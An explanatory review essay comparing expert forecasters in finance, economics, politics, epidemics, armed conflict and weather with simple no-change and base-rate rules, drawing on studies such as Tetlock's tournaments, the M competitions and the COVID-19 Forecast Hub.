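Financial analysts follow particular companies closely and get guidance from their managers, so they should have a better chance than most experts of beating a simple rule. Early studies found that they did beat one. In one study of 424 companies from 1969 to 1979, analysts forecasting eight months before the end of the financial year were off by 16.4% of actual earnings on average, against 20.3% for a no-change forecast. Most other early samples were smaller and also consisted largely of big, established companies.

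Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) tested this again with far more companies in *A Re-Examination of Analysts’ Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*. A no-change forecast of annual earnings per share beat analysts at longer horizons, for smaller or younger companies, and when analysts predicted large changes.

The figures below come from the 2010 draft by Bradshaw and colleagues, which covers 1983 to 2008. The forecasts for the current year cover 10,919 companies. The draft measures errors as a share of the company's stock price, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). A positive number means the analysts' consensus was more accurate.

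| Months before the earnings announcement | Age of the earnings figure used as "no change" | Analysts' advantage (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year before the target year | 282 |
| 11 | 1 year before | 35 |
| 21 | 2 years before | 3 |
| 23 | 2 years before | −14 |
| 24 | 3 years before | 66 |
| 35 | 3 years before | −41 |

The analysts' advantage jumps from −14 to 66 between months 23 and 24 because the no-change forecast switches to an older figure there. Old data also explains much of their large lead just before an announcement, when they have seen results for the year's first three quarters and the no-change rule uses none of them. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated the rule with each new quarter, the analysts' biggest advantage at any horizon fell from 282 basis points to 62. The updated rule matched or beat the analysts at almost every horizon in the third year.

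The third-year result depends on what counts as an analyst's forecast. Few analysts predict earnings three years ahead, so for most companies Bradshaw and colleagues extended the two-year forecast using the analysts' long-term growth rate. Where analysts had published an explicit three-year forecast, they beat the annual no-change rule throughout, by 54 basis points at 24 months and 20 at 35 months. The weakness in the third year therefore came from the extrapolated growth rates.

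Company age also made a large difference. Eleven months ahead, analysts' errors were 12% smaller than those of the no-change rule for companies with at least five years of records, but only 4% smaller for companies in their first year. At 35 months, the rule's errors were smaller than the analysts' by 12 basis points for the older group and 116 for the newest companies. The analysts' extra information helped least with young companies, which are harder for everyone to predict.

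Overly high forecasts explain part of this. Analysts seldom forecast a fall in earnings. At 23 months before the announcement, 47,260 forecasts were for a rise and 3,903 for a fall, and the median forecast was too high. For the third of forecasts with the largest predicted changes, the no-change rule was more accurate by 69 basis points at 35 months. Close to the announcement, the analysts' large predicted changes were well founded, and their forecasts were more accurate than the no-change rule by a wide margin. We would expect this pattern when experts predict more change than their information supports.

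The results for predicted falls are less certain. In the draft, analysts easily beat the no-change rule, but the published version reports the reverse. The published version also adds a third forecast, which naively extends analysts' one-year-ahead figures. This forecast was the most accurate for earnings two and three years ahead. As with inflation, the best method used expert forecasts for the near future and a simple rule after that.

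Lacina, Lee and Xu (2012), in *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings*, found that analysts' forecasts four and five years ahead were no more accurate than a no-change forecast, with or without general economic growth added to it.

### Recessions and long-run growth

Forecasters of national output make a different mistake by predicting too little change. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Pooling countries helps because one country's recent history contains too few recessions for reliable statistics (San Francisco Fed, *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*). Of the 153 recessions in the sample, the consensus of private economists had predicted only five by April of the year before (count also cited in BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

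Sixty-three countries over 23 years give at most 1,449 yearly outcomes, and the 153 recessions were at least a tenth of them. Always forecasting "no recession", the equivalent of a no-change forecast for an event, would have missed all 153. At that distance, the consensus missed 148, so its yes-or-no record on recessions was almost the same.

Part of this failure comes from treating a growth forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of recession. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in normal years and shrinks by 2% in recessions. With a 10% chance of recession, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is growth of 2.5%. That forecast falls below zero only when the chance of recession exceeds 60%. A forecaster could see the risk double or triple and still be right to publish a positive number. Counting predicted recessions therefore understates what forecasters know, and scoring their stated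 probabilities would be a fairer test.

Forecasters react slowly to recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* reports that they generally knew recession years would be different and revised their forecasts faster in those years, but still badly underestimated the size of the recession until the year was almost over. They also missed strong booms. Official forecasts were virtually identical to private ones, so having both gave little extra protection. An analysis described by BNN Bloomberg found a similar record at the International Monetary Fund. Even by the spring of the recession year, the Fund was projecting fewer than a quarter of the downturns that took place.

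American economists recognise recessions, but usually late. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts eight recession calls that matched real downturns and only two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022. Most of the correct calls came after the downturn had begun, so they gave little warning.

A no-change forecast of the growth rate misses both the point when growth turns negative and the recovery that follows. It also works poorly over decades. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. Unusually fast growth rarely lasts, and growth rates tend to move back towards the world average. They used this finding to criticise long-range forecasts that assumed China and India would keep growing rapidly.

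Their finding counts against both a no-change forecast of growth and a trend forecast of income, because the two are the same forecast. A wrong growth rate produces large errors over long periods. After 20 years, a country growing by 8% a year is 4.7 times as rich, but at 2% it is only 1.5 times as rich. Pritchett and Summers did not predict that fast growers would stop growing, and a no-change forecast of income would also have been wrong in most countries. The safer starting point was a growth rate between the country's recent one and the world average. They also stressed that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than forecasters usually allowed.

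### Forecasting competitions

Few of these studies report how many individual forecasters beat a no-change forecast. The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, come closer to this because many entrants forecast the same series. But most entries were statistical or machine-learning methods rather than judgments by subject experts, so the results show how hard it is to improve on a simple rule using past data and provide little evidence about the value of specialist knowledge.

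The M4 forecasting competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. Only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat the no-change baseline, which was adjusted for seasonal patterns, and none beat a simple average of three standard smoothing methods. The winning entry combined smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than that average.

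M5, in 2020, asked for 28 days of forecasts of sales at Walmart, the American retailer. Of 5,507 teams:

- 2,666 (48%) beat a forecast equal to the latest day's sales;
- 1,972 (36%) beat a forecast that repeated the pattern of the latest week;
- 415 (8%) beat the organisers' best standard method, a form of exponential smoothing.

Anyone could enter, so the median team may not have been made up of competent professionals. The best team's error was more than 20% lower than that of the best standard method. The same contest can therefore be cited as evidence both that most entrants failed to beat a no-change forecast and that good forecasters beat it easily.

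The M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, covered financial markets. Teams ranked 100 shares and funds by estimating the chance that each would finish in each fifth of the group by return over the next four weeks. The baseline was a base-rate forecast that gave every fifth a 20% chance. Only 38 of 163 teams (23%) beat it. Market returns have few patterns that a method can learn from past data, whereas sales have weekly ones.

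### Results by horizon and kind of series

| Series | Within the current quarter or so | About a year ahead | Several years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | No change matches or beats models | No change usually wins | Some models win occasionally |
| US inflation, in stable times | Experts win clearly | Experts beat the latest quarter but only tie with a five-year median | Not compared here |
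| Company earnings | Analysts win clearly | Analysts win narrowly | No change ties or wins, except against explicit three-year forecasts |
| National growth | Experts recognise recessions, often late | Experts miss most recessions, as does "always no" | The world average is a better guide than recent growth |

Outside the currency markets, the horizon matters a lot because experts' main advantage is fresh information. An analyst who has seen three quarterly reports knows most of the year's earnings, but those reports are of little use for predicting earnings three years later. The best simple rule for long-range forecasts also differs between series. For quarterly inflation in stable times and for national growth rates, an average worked best, and repeating the latest value did badly.

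The no-change forecast lost badly in Mincer and Zarnowitz's study of consumer spending, which had a large, steady drift compared with its random movements. None of the series in the table has such a drift.

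## Tournaments of political experts and prediction markets

In the largest early test of political forecasting, experts were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than rules that predicted more of the same. Experts have done better in some later tests, particularly on subjects they knew well. But the best-known of those tests, the Good Judgment Project, compared people with other people, so it is only indirect evidence about no-change forecasts.

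### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes some 280 experts who made about 28,000 predictions. The experts, who all took part anonymously, included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field.

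Each question offered three outcomes, and the experts rated how likely each one was on a scale from 0 to 10. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

Tetlock compared the experts with three kinds of mechanical forecast. Random guessing gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Statistical models predicted each variable from its own past values and those of related variables. Extrapolation rules predicted more of the same. On the election question, this was a no-change forecast of the government's position, but on the growth question it was a trend forecast that output would keep rising at its recent rate.

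The statistical models beat everyone. The average expert lost narrowly to the extrapolation rules, but accounts differ on how the best experts did. Gardner and Tetlock divide the experts roughly into two groups and report that the more accurate group sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reads the main chart in Tetlock's book as showing that even simple extrapolation beat every group of people. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, says in its summary of the book that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. Tetlock used several rules and two measures of accuracy, so all three accounts could be correct.

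Experience and subject knowledge had little effect on the experts' accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock's "foxes", who combined many sources and doubted grand theories, did better than random guessing, while his "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse.

Overconfidence can give even a knowledgeable expert a result like the hedgehogs'. When the squared errors on all three outcomes are added up, equal odds always score 0.67. An expert who puts 90% on one outcome and 5% on each of the others has to be right 62% of the time to match that. An expert who puts 50% on the favourite and 25% on each of the others has to be right only 42% of the time.

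Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts removed much of their disadvantage. According to Collins, the average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, which beat about 70% of foxes. The hedgehogs made extreme mistakes in different directions, so many of the mistakes cancelled out.

According to CXO Advisory's summary, the experts also overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and specialists exaggerated the likelihood of rare events more than well-informed outsiders did. One possible reason is that people who can imagine many routes to an outcome give each route too much weight. In one of Tetlock's side experiments, he asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the future into detailed scenarios involving separatist election victories, referendum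 results and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

### Why "no better than chimps" is wrong

The average expert in the book beat random guessing by a small margin, but foxes and hedgehogs differed widely in accuracy. Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, the only non-experts in the comparison, did much worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. Journalists and politicians often summarise the book as proof that experts predict no better than chimps, a summary that Tetlock and colleagues reject in their 2023 paper.

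The economist Bryan Caplan argues that even this understates what experts know. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he says the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps guessing at random. Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions", which experts would have answered well. The three answer options also ruled out absurd guesses, such as growth of a million per cent.

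This is a good objection to the comparison with chimps, but not to the comparison with a no-change forecast. Easy questions are usually easy because nothing is going to change, so a no-change forecast gets them right too. Suppose that on a set of hard questions, equal odds score 0.67, experts score 0.62 and the no-change forecast scores 0.60. If we add an equal number of easy questions, where the status quo always continues and every expert knows it will, experts and the no-change forecast both score close to 0 on them, while equal odds still score 0.67. The experts' overall average falls to about 0.31, less than half the chimps' 0.67, but the no-change forecast's average falls to about 0.30.

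The experts may also have done poorly because they didn't try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study had no public winners or losers and was not designed to get the best out of anyone. It measured how accurate experts typically are when little depends on the answer, and many of them may make predictions in the media under similar conditions.

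### Forecasts over 25 years

The forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and border changes were a small side project of the same study. Tetlock and colleagues could not score all of them until 2022. The table shows Brier scores. "Experts" are specialists in the subject, and "non-experts" are the other forecasters in the project.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Always "no" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
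|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At five years, the nuclear experts only tied with "always no". Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come out "yes" by then (Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998), so "always no" had almost no error to improve on. At 25 years, when more countries had had time to change, the experts' error was 58% lower than that of "always no", and the non-experts' was 33% lower.

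When forecasting border changes, specialists and generalists both beat "always no" at every horizon, but specialists did no better than generalists. Well-informed generalists apparently also had whatever knowledge was useful for predicting these changes. Errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

The forecasters agreed with the no-change forecast most of the time. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Some of those zeros were small risks, because they were told to round down if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. They gained their advantage by picking out the exceptions. Over 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

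They were also usually right when they called a change more likely than not. Across all horizons, 77% of the nuclear experts' forecasts above 50% came true, compared with 55% of the non-experts'. On borders, the figures were 76% for experts and 73% for non-experts. The forecasters' main failing on borders was missing changes. Their average probabilities were slightly too low at every horizon, the opposite of the bias in the larger study.

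The nuclear experts' knowledge could be fairly simple. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce their forecasts: Does a country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its existence is under threat? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could pressure or incentives make it stop? One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006.

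These results rest on very little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists. The 1997 group had 34 members, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. The five "yes" answers on nuclear weapons at 25 years came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. The nine border changes also overlapped, with three involving Ethiopia. The nuclear results could have been very different if the experts had been wrong about one or two countries.

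The researchers concede that their choice of countries also helped the forecasters. For nuclear weapons, they picked countries with a current or abandoned weapons programme or a plausible capacity to build one. For borders, they picked disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could see or imagine.

Most forecasters who gave a chance of 10% or more over five years raised their forecasts for ten and 25 years by less than a constant risk implies. A constant risk of 10% over five years, for example, implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. This error left their long-range forecasts too close to "always no". Nuclear experts came closest to the correct arithmetic.

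A question on nuclear war shows the limits of scoring forecasts against a single run of history. In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. Other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No one did, so "always no" had a perfect score of zero, and the experts' 0.01 beat the others' 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85, the others 0.73 and "always no" 1. We can't tell from the record whether the risk was low or whether it was substantial and the world was lucky.

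### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which five research teams forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, so their success was mostly not luck.

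The project reported beating the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also reported beating university rivals by 30% to 70%, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. Kokotajlo interprets these percentages as reductions in Brier score. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* now attributes the win over the analysts to the project's best method of combining forecasts, although people often credit superforecasters. None of these comparisons was with a no-change forecast. The simplest baseline was random guessing, which scored 0.53.

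We can still estimate how a no-change forecast, which here means always answering "no", would have done. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are double the usual ones, and "always no" would have scored twice the share of questions that came out "yes". The best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14, and Kokotajlo puts the project's combined forecasts close to that. If every question had been yes-or-no, "always no" would have matched that score only if about 7% had come out "yes". The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%, so a share that low is unlikely. A middling forecaster scored about 0.32, which "always no" would have matched if 16% had come out "yes". The project's combined forecasts therefore very probably beat a no-change forecast, but the typical volunteer may not have.

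*Forecasting Tournaments* attributes gains of about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, to training, and to having people work in teams or markets. Better statistical methods of combining forecasts added another 35% compared with a plain average. Those methods moved the average away from 50%, because people who each have only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. For instance, doubling the log-odds turns an average of 20% into 6%. When most forecasters lean towards "no", this moves the combined forecast closer to the no-change answer.

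The training taught several principles, and forecasters could tag the ones they had used. Only "comparison classes" (reference classes) had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the particular case. So the superforecasters seem to have done well partly by using base rates, though the tournament did not score a base-rate forecast for comparison.

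Most of the questions were about events less than a year away. A good record on these does not show that the same people could beat a simple rule over 10 or 25 years.

### Experts on threats to American democracy

Surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly ask their colleagues about the state of American democracy, offer a more recent test of whether experts predict too much change. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Little and Bright Line Watch, checked 69 forecasts of clearly bad events, such as political violence that kills more than ten people after a disputed election. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%.

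The next table compares the experts' scores with those of two simple rules. The rules' scores follow from the 22% share when each event counts equally.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.22 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Base rate of 22% | 0.17 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median expert, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

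The typical expert was barely more accurate than "always no" and less accurate than the base rate. Even the experts' median forecast only tied with the base rate. But the experts ranked the events much better than these scores suggest. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened. Thirteen of the 16 above 75% did, and "always no" would have missed all 13.

The adjustment replaces each forecast with the rate at which similar forecasts came true. For example, it cut the forecast from 50% to 14% for the removal of the Senate parliamentarian by June 2025, but it barely changed the highest forecasts. The adjusted median had 55% less error than "always no" and about 40% less than the base rate. The gains would probably be smaller on new questions, because the researchers fitted the adjustment to the same 69 events they used to score it. The base rate in the table also benefits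 from hindsight.

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group and the most accurate, but they still overestimated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy did worst. The surveys included too few neutral or good events to show whether the experts overestimated the probability of bad events in particular or of change in general. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a general tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of very probable ones. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, specialists gave higher probabilities of disaster than superforecasters did.

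The latest results are a reason not to overcorrect. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) tracks 37 possible threats to democracy in 2025 and 2026 on Metaculus. By August 2026, 11 of them (30%) had happened. Four of those happened before the questions opened in December 2025, so only the other 33 events test forecasting, and seven of them happened. Five of the seven were the events forecasters had rated most likely, but they had given the other two probabilities of only 13% and 7%.

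The two surprises arose partly because forecasters missed events that had already happened, which is a risk for anyone who answers "no" because nothing seems to be happening. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. A former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress on 20 January 2026, soon enough after active duty to meet the question's criteria. The Metaculus forecast was still 7% when the question was settled, whereas two AI forecasting systems had found the case and given 99% and 100%. The other question, about a large government contract following a political donation, was settled after an AI system pointed to a qualifying contract.

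These questions also show that a "no change" forecast can mean predicting "yes". For 2027 and 2028, Metaculus forecasters gave at least a 75% chance to eight events, including mass pardons of the president's allies and a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. All eight had already happened in 2025 or 2026. A forecast that recent conditions will continue is therefore "yes", while a rule that always predicts "no" ignores those recent events. The AI forecasters disagreed in a similar way about whether to judge the chance of prosecutions of political opponents from the decades since Watergate, which give a low base rate, or from the past two years, which give a high one.

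### "Nothing ever happens" on prediction markets

People who bet on the news sometimes say that "nothing ever happens". Around seven in ten resolved questions on Polymarket and Metaculus have ended in "no", but some of those results reflect how people write questions. If a site lists an election with ten candidates as ten yes-or-no contracts, nine will end in "no" whoever wins, even if the government changes completely.

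The share of "no" results also can't show whether betting on "no" is profitable, because that depends on the price. The bot that bought only "no" on Polymarket lost money, but one bot's losses are weak evidence about markets in general.

ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on unresolved questions, including some from prediction markets, provides better evidence that market prices are hard to improve on. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The two that came close were an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters.

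Copying the market's latest price is a kind of no-change forecast, because it assumes that this probability is still the best one, just as today's exchange rate is a good forecast of tomorrow's. This is very different from predicting that the event won't happen. If prices match the true frequencies, "always no" has a higher Brier score than the market by the average squared price of "yes". Suppose half the contracts are priced at 5% and half at 48.4%, so that the average is 26.7%, the share of Polymarket's markets that ended in "yes". "Always no" then scores 0.267 and the market 0.149.

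Betting on "no" could still be profitable in markets on unlikely outcomes if traders overestimate rare events, as people often do in surveys. But a short winning streak is poor evidence that the strategy is profitable. Someone who buys "no" at 97 cents gains 3 cents on each win and loses 97 cents on each loss, so one loss cancels about 32 wins. If the event has a 5% chance, the bet loses 2 cents on average, but a trader who makes 30 independent bets of this kind still has a 21% chance of winning them all.

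## Epidemic, conflict and weather forecasts scored in real time

Tournament organisers choose which questions to ask, and their choices affect how often "no change" is right. Epidemic, conflict and weather forecasting largely avoid this problem, because teams predict the same quantities for every place on a fixed schedule. For epidemics and conflicts, simple rules based on recent data often beat many of the teams. These rules are least accurate when an epidemic wave or a war begins or ends, but many expert models fail then too. But weather forecasters routinely beat both the no-change forecast and the seasonal average up to about two weeks ahead.

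### COVID-19 and influenza

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. More than 90 teams contributed, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The Hub's baseline was a no-change forecast. Its central estimate was the latest week's figure, and the width of the ranges around it depended on how much the weekly figures had changed in the past.

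The Hub's main measure of error, the weighted interval score, combines the scores of several forecast ranges. A range's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better, so a team does best with narrow ranges that still contain the outcome.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) did the same for reported cases. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers the CDC's contest to predict flu hospital admissions, which has a similar baseline.

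| Quantity | Period | Models that beat the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, by state | April 2020 to October 2021 | 18 of 27 |
| COVID-19 cases, by state or territory | July 2020 to December 2021 | 7 of 22 |
| Flu admissions | 2021–22 season | 6 of 23 |
| Flu admissions | 2022–23 season | 12 of 18 |

Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but by their count only a minority of teams beat it in state forecasts, and 11 beat it in national forecasts.

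Deaths were easier to predict than cases because infected people usually appear in the case counts before they die, so a rise in cases gives early warning of a rise in deaths. Forecasters had no equally clear warning of a rise in cases. This probably also explains why the models' advantage on deaths grew with the horizon, from 11 models beating the baseline one week ahead to 19 four weeks ahead. With company earnings, the experts' advantage shrank as the horizon grew. Distant forecasts of deaths were still inaccurate. The two teams that predicted deaths in every state 20 weeks ahead made errors about three to four times as large as at one week, mainly because their forecasts made too little allowance for increases.

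Combining the teams' forecasts greatly improved accuracy. The Hub's combined forecast of deaths had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. The worst individual model had more than three times the baseline's error.

Some of the models' success came from handling bad data well. The baseline for deaths tended to do worst when a state reported a large backlog in one week, because it then predicted the same inflated number for the following weeks. Most other models had no unusual errors at those times.

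The 2024–25 flu season was harder to forecast. National hospital admissions passed 50,000 a week, at least double the previous season's peak, and they peaked twice. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that one model, JHUAPL-DMD, beat both the no-change forecast and one of the contest's historically strongest models during the first five weeks. The model's developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers only those five weeks. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that another model, Influpaint, improved from the middle of the field in 2022–23 to near the top in 2024–25.

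### When epidemic waves turn

The models of COVID-19 deaths tended to predict too few as a wave rose and too many as it fell. Forecasts that stay too close to the latest figure produce this pattern, so the models shared some of the no-change forecast's weakness. The Hub's combined forecast made its largest four-week errors in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better. But the most accurate models changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, so nobody could have known which ones to trust.

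Case forecasts failed more badly. Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most teams' forecasts were worst in the rising phase and second worst in the falling phase. The no-change forecast beat most teams in both phases, but only because its ranges were wider.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose a state had 100 cases last week and will have 200 next week. A team predicts 130, with a 95% range of 110 to 150. The no-change forecast is 100, with a 95% range of 20 to 180. Each range is scored by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which it missed, and lower scores are better. The team scores 40 + 40 × 50 = 2,040, and the no-change forecast scores 160 + 40 × 20 = 960. The no-change forecast wins because the team's range was too narrow, even though the team's central estimate was closer and it correctly predicted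 that cases would rise.

Overconfidence of this kind was common. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. At the peaks, many models predicted that cases would keep rising. A trend forecast works in the middle of a wave but also overshoots at the peak.

The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set, the combined forecast had its largest errors, and reported cases fell outside its 95% range in most places at every horizon. Only that combined forecast and one team's model, LNQ-ens1, had beaten the baseline in all four phases. LNQ-ens1's team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its model was not scored on the hardest period.

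European results were similar. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that most models beat a no-change forecast in early 2021, but often failed to do so for cases in autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly. Over both periods, the combined forecast of cases did not beat the no-change forecast three and four weeks ahead.

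### Armed conflict

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. In its first prediction competition, teams predicted how deaths from conflicts involving a state would change in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. They made separate forecasts for whole countries and for grid cells about 55 km across.

Accounts of the result differ. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) says that models could predict changes better than a baseline. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that a no-change forecast beat most entries on common measures. The choice of measure explains much of the difference. The no-change forecast beat every country-level entry on a score based on absolute errors, with an added penalty for predicting the wrong direction.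 The judges relied on squared error instead and concluded that some entries did better than no change.

The choice of error measure matters so much because most of the data are zeros. According to Hegre and colleagues, 87% of monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for grid cells show no deaths. In one of their examples, a place has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none, so the expected number is 1.2. A forecaster who knows these odds and predicts 1.2 has an average absolute error of about 2.4, twice that of someone who always predicts zero. The informed forecaster's average squared error is lower, but only by 1%.

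Counts of zero are less common over longer periods. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), using a broader count of conflict deaths, reports that 77 countries (40%) had at least one between August 2024 and July 2025, but only 8.9% of the grid cells in Africa and part of the Middle East had any in that period.

For the second competition, VIEWS asked teams to give probabilities for the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Hegre and colleagues described the contest before that period ended, so their scores are for simple rules applied to earlier years. The table shows the average error per country and month. For a rule that predicts a single number, this is essentially the absolute error.

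| Year | Always zero | Latest month repeated | Range of the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |
| Average | 57 | 158 | 49 |

The first two rules are both forms of "no change", one for an event and the other for a level. But for a country at war, "always zero" predicts immediate peace, while repeating the latest month predicts that the war will continue at the same intensity.

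That second rule used the deaths of October 2022 as its forecast for every month of 2023, and predicted at least 11 times as many deaths as occurred, probably because the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region stopped with a truce in November 2022. The third rule treats each of a country's last 12 months as equally likely to recur, so one unusually deadly month has less influence. It was the best of the three on average, but it assigns zero probability to war in a country that has been peaceful for a year.

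A forecast's apparent accuracy also depends on whether it predicts the level of violence or changes in that level. Suppose three countries had 0, 100 and 5,000 deaths last year and have 20, 60 and 5,500 this year. A no-change forecast of the levels has an almost perfect correlation with the outcomes because it identifies which country has the big war. But it misses the outbreak in the first country, the decline in the second and the escalation in the third. Vesco and colleagues say that researchers have become much better at predicting that existing wars and peace will continue, but that even sophisticated models still miss changes. In October 2020, for example, most country-level entries missed the outbreak in Tanzania as violence spread from Mozambique.

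An elaborate model can also behave much like a simple rule. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023 that closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map cells, but only seven cells had that many. A rival model that searches for similar patterns in past conflicts predicted eight such cells.

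### Weather

Weather forecasters have a much better record. Climate Impact Company, a consultancy, reviewed 30 days of temperature forecasts for North America in late 2025. The two best models came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One is based on atmospheric physics, and the other, AIFS ENS, is an AI model. The table shows the approximate correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal temperatures, and what that correlation implies if the forecasts are unbiased and well scaled.

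| Days ahead | Correlation with the outcome | Squared error compared with the seasonal average | Persistence needed for "no change" to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 0.85 | 72% lower | 0.86 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.70 | 49% lower | 0.75 |

The last column shows how strongly today's departure from normal would have to correlate with the departure on the later dates for a no-change forecast to match the models. Warm and cold spells over land usually fade too quickly for that, so the models also beat the no-change forecast comfortably.

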